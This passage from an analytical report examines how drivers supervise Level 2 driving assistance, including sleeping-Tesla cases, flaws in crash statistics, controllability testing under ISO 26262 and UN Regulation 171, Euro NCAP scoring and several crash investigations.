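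| False alarms | Learns to silence warnings without checking the road | Confirm inattention with a second sensor before warning |
| Misleading names | Expects more than the system can do | Name the system after the help it gives |
| Confidence without grounds | Stops checking what the display shows as detected | Show doubt, and check the display against independent measurements |

The same movement can be right or wrong, so the driver needs to know the reason for it. If a car slows on an open road, the driver cannot tell whether it has detected a distant queue or is braking for a shadow. A display that marks the object the car has detected lets the driver check whether it is there. UN Regulation 171 requires signals that help the driver understand what the system is about to do.

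Small steering corrections can delay the driver in noticing a fault. Suppose a driver recognises a fault only when the car is three times as far off centre as it typically wanders. If it typically wanders by 7 cm, the driver notices the one-degree drift after 21 cm, or 0.4 seconds. If it wanders by 15 cm, the driver notices the drift only after 45 cm, or 0.8 seconds. The driver in the opening example, who had 0.2 seconds to spare, would now cross the line. A system that constantly makes small, harmless corrections can therefore be harder to supervise than one that holds a steady course slightly off centre.

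A system's name sets drivers' expectations before they first use it. In an earlier survey, IIHS found that many consumers thought Level 2 systems were practically self-driving. In December 2025, a California judge ruled that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, according to a letter from two US senators published by Senator Markey's office (2026). UNECE says manufacturers should not advertise with terms that national authorities have found misleading, and bars them from misdescribing a system's capabilities in customer materials.

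A display that overstates how well the car is tracking the lane is harder to spot than a misleading name. In the cars that Yang and colleagues studied, the display indicated that the car had lost the lane in only about half of the seconds when the markings were hard to perceive. A driver who has learned to rely on such a display will look at it instead of the road. If the designer cannot make the lane symbol trustworthy, it is better to leave it out.

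### The dispute over sleeping Tesla drivers

On 9 September 2026, US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the transport secretary whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. He cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. His office's press release, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), lists his questions, including what findings would lead NHTSA to treat the monitoring as a safety defect.

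Tesla says its systems require fully attentive drivers. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that neither Tesla nor NHTSA immediately commented on the lawmaker's letter. In late November, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reported that dozens of dangerous cases had occurred in the United States and Canada.

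The videos cannot show how common this is, because nobody knows how many drivers fall asleep without being filmed, or how many would have fallen asleep in an ordinary car. They also do not always show which system was on. Carscoops notes that a sleeping driver filmed in a Model X might have been using Full Self-Driving (FSD) or the older Autopilot. But even if such cases are rare, the monitoring has failed whenever a supervised system keeps driving for minutes while the driver sleeps.

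Some drivers told NBC News that they had evaded the cabin camera by wearing sunglasses or blocking its view. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* says that a folded banknote over the camera is enough. In countries that apply UN Regulation 171, the system should not activate if the camera is covered. Sunglasses are harder to counter, because a system that falls back on head position may miss a driver who is asleep with their head upright.

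Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that Tesla reportedly shows to tired drivers: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had raised the same concern with Tesla in 2025. She wrote that the message recommends the system when the driver may be unable to supervise it, and implies that it can drive safely without supervision. She also pointed to Tesla's public statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention". The Next Web reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called sleeping through the journey the "acid test" for self-driving.

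The best argument for the prompt is that a tired driver who keeps going may be safer with help. But the car can help without relying on that driver to supervise, by braking in an emergency and steering back only when it starts to leave its lane. It should also recommend a break. If FSD is already on when the driver falls asleep, switching it off would leave nobody steering, so the system should keep driving while it warns the driver, and then stop the car.

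NHTSA is already investigating about 3.2 million Teslas with FSD, but over poor visibility, not drivers falling asleep. Popa (2026) points out in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that the European approval rests on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed. That makes it hard for outsiders to check how well the monitoring performed.

### Whether better driving makes up for less attention

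A more capable system might reduce crashes even if its driver pays less attention. Suppose unaided drivers fail to stop at 2 in every 1,000 stop signs, while Koopman's car fails at 1 in 1,000 and its driver catches none of its errors. The car would still run half as many stop signs as unaided drivers. Koopman's argument shows that the manufacturer cannot count on the driver to catch the car's errors, but it does not show that the car is more dangerous than manual driving.

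Monitoring still matters in this example. If better monitoring led the driver to catch half of the car's errors, the car would run only 1 stop sign in 2,000. The manufacturer therefore has to compare its system both with manual driving and with the same system under stricter monitoring.

Evidence of an overall benefit is limited. In 2020, IIHS wrote that adaptive cruise control alone may improve safety, but that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a similar benefit from adding lane centring. Today's systems do much more, and Tesla executives have claimed that a car using FSD is "10x safer" than one driven by a person, or has 85% fewer crashes.

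In their letter to NHTSA, the senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal set out four faults in Tesla's comparison, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation:

- Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash only if FSD was on within the last 5 seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30.
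- Its data can omit crashes that destroy the car's communication equipment.

The first two make other cars look worse, and the last two can make FSD look better. The 5-second window matters for a supervised system because a driver may take over in a bad situation and then crash. Of the 55 Autosteer crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, as many as 12 happened 5 seconds or more after the override.

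NHTSA cannot settle the question with its own data because it does not require manufacturers to report how far their cars travel with the system on. The senators asked it to collect that distance, along with the number of cars, the severity of each crash, the type of road and the driving conditions. Analysts could then compare cars of the same model and age on similar roads, with the system on and off, using one definition of a crash. They would also have to account for drivers who switch the system on mainly when driving is easy.

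Drivers cover enough distance for such a comparison. Suppose that these cars have one airbag crash per million kilometres in manual driving, and that the system prevents a fifth of them. An analyst would need about 350 million km with the system on and another 350 million km with it off to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each of the 3.2 million cars in NHTSA's investigation would have to drive only about 110 km in each condition.

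To measure the effect of attention, a manufacturer could give randomly chosen cars stricter monitoring software and compare their crashes with those of the other cars. IIHS could not isolate this effect in the Volvos because its three groups differed in how researchers had recruited them as well as in their software. Random assignment would remove that problem. If the cars with stricter monitoring crashed just as often, the manufacturer would have evidence that its system can tolerate a less attentive driver.

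## Testing whether drivers can intervene

In a controllability test, a manufacturer causes a particular fault on purpose and records what drivers do, to learn whether they can correct it. This gives a result sooner than comparing crash rates, which takes hundreds of millions of kilometres and can begin only once the cars are on the road. The result applies only to that fault in that situation, and to the kind of driver who took part.

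### Causing a fault on purpose

Suppose the fault is the full-strength steering error on a straight motorway from the earlier calculation. The driver has to start steering back within about 0.8 seconds to keep the tyre inside the line. The test measures how many drivers start in time.

Engineers inject the false command between the driving software and the component that enforces the actuator limits. The limits then act on the command as they would on the road, so drivers face the worst steering the software can cause. In Mole and colleagues' experiment, drivers had more time left at takeover when the fault was mild, so testing with a milder fault could make the system look easier to control than it is.

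This fault is too dangerous to stage on a public road. On a closed track, drivers can feel the car move, but the next lane must be empty or hold only a soft target, and a safety driver needs a second set of controls. A simulator can show a realistic lorry alongside, but it doesn't give drivers the same physical cues.

The participants should be ordinary licence holders of all ages, not the company's test drivers. Some should already have used the system for weeks, because experienced users are more likely to have stopped watching closely.

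Participants must not know that a fault is coming. The experimenters can ask for consent to unexpected events, describe the drive as a study of comfort, and let the system drive without error for half an hour before the fault. George and colleagues balanced the hazard's positions in their overtaking experiment so that drivers could not learn where to look. But only the response to each driver's first fault should count, because later faults are no longer a real surprise.

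Before the first drive, the experimenters should write down what counts as a pass. If the tyre must stay inside the line, the driver has 0.8 seconds. If the car only has to miss another car in the middle of the next lane, the driver has 1.0 second. A driver who steers back so hard that the car leaves the other side of the lane has also failed.

Finally, the experimenters count every driver who experienced the fault, including any who never reacted. They may discard a run if the equipment failed, but not because the driver was looking at a phone. With 20 passes and one failure, the data support a controllability of at least 79%. If the experimenters drop that failure as "inattentive", the figure rises to 86%.

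### What 20 successes prove

If a share *p* of all drivers can control the fault, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drivers all succeed is *p* to the power *n*. For a controllability of 85% and 20 drivers:

0.85²⁰ = 0.039

If only 85% of drivers could control a system, all 20 drivers in a test would succeed less than 5% of the time. A test in which all 20 succeed therefore supports, at 95% confidence, the conclusion that at least 85% of drivers can control the system.

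The 20-driver rule comes from RESPONSE 3, a European project that wrote a code of practice for developing driver assistance in the 2000s. ISO 26262 cites the code and accepts 20 passes out of 20 as adequate evidence for a rating of C2, although C2 nominally means that at least 90% of drivers can avoid harm. The standard also concedes that a test may not be feasible for C1, which requires 99%. The numbers show why:

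| Controllability supported at 95% confidence | Drivers needed if none fails | Drivers needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A manufacturer that wants to support its C2 rating by the standard's own definition should test 29 drivers, not 20.

Good systems also often fail under this rule. If 95% of drivers can control the fault, all 20 will succeed in only 36% of tests, so a manufacturer will often be tempted to make a small change and test again. If only 85% of drivers can control it, the system has a 4% chance of passing one test, but an 18% chance of passing at least one of five. The manufacturer therefore has to report every attempt.

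We can read published experiments in the same way. In the study by Nkusi and colleagues, 20 of 22 drivers avoided the barricade. This result supports a controllability of at least 74%, which is too low for a C2 rating.

For rare faults, a small test leaves a wide range of possible harm. Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible with drivers being able to control 85% of faults or 99% of them. Suppose a fault occurs once per million kilometres in a fleet of a million cars, each driven 15,000 km a year. The fleet will have 15,000 such faults a year, of which 2,250 will go uncorrected if drivers can control 85%, and 150 if they can control 99%.

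The fault's rarity also makes the test less realistic. A driver in this fleet would encounter the fault once in 67 years on average, so nearly everyone who encounters it will never have seen it before, often after years without trouble. Test participants who have supervised the system for half an hour may respond faster than those drivers would.

### What the Joint Research Centre measured

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has tested Level 2 cars in real traffic, but with safety drivers and without injected faults. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) reports a week of tests on Interstate 24 near Nashville in autumn 2024. The JRC ran them in the United States because cars there already had features closely resembling the most complex systems that UN rules were going to cover.

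The researchers identified 692 lane changes, some of them manual, by six cars. Five of the cars could assist with lane changes on that road. Four of these moved sideways more gently than human drivers and took about 7 seconds or more to change lanes, while the fifth took about 5 seconds.

The speed curves that Mattas and colleagues fitted can be used to estimate how soon a supervising driver would have to steer back to keep each car from crossing the line. The estimates assume that the tyre starts 0.8 m from the line and that the driver's correction immediately produces an acceleration of 3 m/s² in the opposite direction. The driver would have to start steering back within 1.7 seconds of the first sideways movement in the quickest car, and within 3.0 seconds in the slowest.

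None of the people in the quickest car said its lane changes felt uncomfortable or unsafe. But people can feel comfortable during a manoeuvre they would be too slow to stop, so a manufacturer cannot use comfort ratings in place of a controllability test.

For three of the cars, the researchers also measured the gap to a vehicle behind in the target lane. They compared it with the minimum gap in UN Regulation 171, which does not apply in the United States, assuming that the driver behind takes 1.4 seconds to react after the car changing lanes starts to move sideways. For a car at 110 km/h moving in front of one at 130 km/h, the minimum is about 43 m. Both human drivers and assistance systems made some lane changes with smaller gaps than the minimum.

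One driver requested an assisted lane change and let the system complete it, but the car cut in so closely that the safety driver behind had to brake harder than 3 m/s². The people in the cars judged it unsafe, and the team did not try to reproduce it. The incident shows why researchers cannot study the most dangerous faults on an open road. It does not show that an ordinary driver would also have let the system finish, because the experiment deliberately placed another car near the gap.

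The JRC has also studied controllability directly. According to GlobalAutoRegs' list of 2025 documents on the regulation, the JRC gave the group drafting the UN rules a summary of its Level 2 tests in April, a study of driver monitoring in May, and the results of studies on vehicle controllability and driver reactions in July.

China asked for evidence of safety six months later. The reply, as summarised in the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, did not mention the JRC's studies.

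### Approval tests under UN Regulation 171

Before approving a system, an authority checks the manufacturer's safety documents under Annex 3 of UN Regulation 171 and has the car driven on a track and on public roads under Annex 4. The document check covers the manufacturer's plan for keeping the car controllable.

Most track tests have a base version with fixed conditions and an extended version in which the testers vary them. In the lane-keeping test, nobody applies force to the steering wheel while the car follows a marked curve. The testers also choose a speed and curve radius that would exceed the manufacturer's declared lateral acceleration by more than 0.3 m/s². Other tests confront the car with stationary vehicles, crossing pedestrians and cyclists, and oncoming traffic at a junction.

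In one base test, the car is travelling at 120 km/h when a vehicle doing 70 km/h moves into its lane. When the lane change ends, the two are about 21 m apart, or 1.5 seconds from a collision. The test confirms that the system responds as the manufacturer declared.

A manufacturer could turn this into a controllability test by suppressing the system's response. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s² would then have to start braking no later than 0.6 seconds after the other vehicle finishes its lane change, which is 3.7 seconds after the lane change began. The driver has time to see the other vehicle moving over, but spends part of that time waiting for the system to brake. Testing ordinary drivers would show how long they wait.

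On public roads, the authority chooses the route and time of day, and must include difficult conditions such as tight bends and a sudden exit from the system's operating limits. UNECE does not require these drives to cover safety-critical situations or failures, which is sensible because other road users have not agreed to take part in an experiment. But it means none of the tests described here measures how an ordinary driver responds to a fault.

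### What manufacturers have to report

Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them. UNECE defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision that injures someone enough to need medical attention, or that sets off airbags or similar devices. The manufacturer must notify the approval authority of any such collision as soon as practical if the system was on at the time or had been on within the previous 5 seconds. It must then investigate whether the system contributed and say what it intends to fix.

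At least once a year, it must also report:

- the number of cars with the system, and the distance they covered with it active and on stand-by
- known safety-critical occurrences
- how often the system responded to an unavailable driver
- how often the system switched itself off, and why
- the share of the active distance driven with a set speed above the limit the system had determined

These figures give regulators the distance travelled, which NHTSA does not collect. But the mandatory list omits how often and how quickly drivers overrode the system, so the annual report does not show when a driver steered back from the edge of an oncoming lane with 0.1 seconds to spare.

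In July 2025, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed amending manufacturers' reporting requirements. In December, the JRC proposed that manufacturers report manoeuvres the system starts while the driver is disengaged. These reports would cover manoeuvres the driver could not have checked, whether or not a crash followed.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, UNECE's members have also adopted guidance on how authorities can use a shared database, DETA, to exchange information about incidents and remedies. However, ETSC's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* objects that reports of system failures, dangerous behaviour and near-collisions remain confidential. Independent researchers therefore cannot check whether drivers on the road intervene as well as those in a manufacturer's test.

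### How Euro NCAP scores the driver's part

Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) grades supervised driving systems separately from the star rating for crash safety. A car can earn up to 100 points for the assistance it gives and up to 100 for keeping the driver engaged, but only the lower score counts. A car that scores 95 for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60, so its manufacturer can raise that score only by improving engagement. Euro NCAP then adds up to 100 points for safety backup, which covers failures, unresponsive drivers and collision avoidance. The top grade requires 160 of the 200 possible points.

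The engagement score has four equal parts: information for buyers, display of the system's status, driver monitoring, and what Euro NCAP calls driving collaboration, which covers what happens when the driver steers against the system.

To test collaboration, the laboratory drives at 72 km/h and turns the steering wheel smoothly one way and then the other over 4 seconds, as if to avoid a pothole. The car moves to about 15 cm from the edge of the lane in the first test and about 50 cm over the edge in the second. The laboratory measures the peak torque with the steering assistance on and off.

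A car gets all 5 points for torque if the driver needs no more than 2.5 N m, or if the assistance increases the steering effort by no more than a third. It gets none if the assistance more than doubles the effort and the torque is above 2.5 N m. A further 20 points depend on how the system reacts. The torque must stay below 5 N m, and the system must keep assisting throughout the pothole manoeuvre. If the driver moves completely into another lane, the system must suspend its steering and then resume automatically in the new lane.

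On a steering wheel with a radius of 0.19 m, a torque of 5 N m corresponds to a force of 26 N at the rim, about half of what UNECE allows. Euro NCAP therefore gives manufacturers a reason to build systems that are much easier to override than the law requires.

For driver monitoring, Euro NCAP gives points to cars that detect long glances away, repeated short ones and phone use, and that warn the driver or intervene. It gives no points for hands-on detection that relies only on steering torque. It offers a bonus for locking the driver out for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. A car that scores less than half of the points for monitoring or for collaboration becomes ineligible for driver-monitoring points in the main safety rating.

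For part of the safety-backup score, the laboratory covers one of the car's sensors while the system is active and the car is driving at no more than 30 km/h. The car earns most of the points if the system cancels within 2 minutes. At 30 km/h, the car could travel a kilometre in that time with a blocked sensor, and the driver would have to catch any resulting error.

These tests give points for designs that should help a driver intervene. But the person turning the wheel in the test knows what is about to happen, so the score measures how much effort it takes to override the system, not whether a surprised driver would override it in time. A suitable name for the system earns 10 points, twice as many as a low override torque.

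### Two Teslas that stopped on the motorway

Crashes show what happens when nobody has prepared the driver, but outsiders can rarely reconstruct how much time the driver had. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes, each of which killed the driver of a 2020 Tesla Model 3 that was stopped in a live motorway lane with a driver assistance system engaged. On 6 October 2025, a lorry on Interstate 4 in Florida struck one of the cars and pushed it into a second lorry. On 31 October, just after 3 am, a pickup truck hit the other from behind in Mesa, Arizona.

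If the system braked by mistake, most of the driver's available time came before the car stopped. A car slowing from 105 km/h at 3.5 m/s² takes 8.3 seconds to stop, and the driver can press the accelerator during that time. Escape is much harder once the car has stopped. If a lorry is approaching at a steady 105 km/h and the stationary car can accelerate at 3 m/s², the car needs a 142 m gap to match the lorry's speed before the lorry reaches it. If the lorry is 200 m away, the driver has 2 seconds to start accelerating.

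However, the system may have braked as designed, since UNECE requires cars to stop when a driver ignores repeated warnings. In that case, the driver was already unable or unwilling to respond, and the question is why the car stopped in a live lane.

Tesla's reports to NHTSA would help distinguish these explanations, but the company redacted the account of each crash as confidential business information. It also redacted the software version, which could show whether an update had changed the car's behaviour, and the field on whether the system was within its intended operating area. The public parts give a speed of zero and confirm that the system was engaged. They do not establish how long the car had been stationary, whether it had warned the driver, or whether the driver had tried to move it.

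### Red lights and a crossed median

Also in October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas, separate from the one on poor visibility. It followed reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes. NHTSA set out to assess, among other things, how much warning and time to respond the drivers had.

At a red light, that time depends on how the car normally brakes. Suppose a car approaches at 70 km/h and the driver can brake at 8 m/s². If the system usually slows at 2.5 m/s², it should start braking 76 m before the stop line. If it doesn't, the driver has 2.7 seconds to start braking and still stop before the line. If the system usually brakes at 4 m/s², the driver can't notice a failure until 47 m before the line, which leaves 1.2 seconds. Investigators therefore need data on the car's ordinary braking as well as data from the crash.

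When a car crosses a median, as one did in a crash in Vineland, New Jersey, reported in October 2026, the time the driver has to intervene depends most on the angle at which the car leaves the road. At 100 km/h, a car takes about 7 seconds to cross a 10 m median if it leaves the road at 3 degrees, but about 2 seconds at 10 degrees. A report that omits the car's path cannot show whether an attentive driver could have prevented the crash.

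### What intervention counts and crash rates leave out

Manufacturers and owners often measure how far a car travels between driver interventions. That figure can help engineers find faults, but it does not measure controllability, partly because some interventions are unnecessary. In the JRC's tests, drivers interrupted several lane changes in one car, and the researchers found no safety reason in the videos and suspected impatience. The figure also leaves out every fault that the driver failed to correct.

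Two fleets with the same number of interventions can therefore differ widely:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Driver interventions | 100 | 100 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 90 | 10 |
| Faults corrected in time | 10 | 90 |
| Faults not corrected in time | 10 | 1 |
| Controllability | 50% | 99% |

A drop in interventions may mean that the system is making fewer mistakes or that drivers are noticing fewer of them.

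Crash rates have a different weakness. They combine the number of faults with the share that drivers correct, so they don't show how much a system's safety depends on driver attention. Suppose two systems each cause one crash per 10 million km while their drivers are attentive. The first makes 100 faults over that distance, and drivers correct 99% of them. The second makes two faults, and drivers correct half. If drivers become less attentive and the share they correct falls by 10 percentage points, the first system will cause 11 crashes over the same distance and the second 1.2.

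A manufacturer can use its own records to better estimate the share of faults that drivers correct on the road. For each intervention, it can simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not acted, and keep only the cases that would have ended in harm. It then adds the crashes and near misses in which the driver acted too late or not at all. The simulation relies on assumptions about how other road users would have behaved, so someone outside the company should check them. If manufacturers included the resulting share in their annual reports, an approval authority could compare it with the share that drivers corrected in the controllability test.
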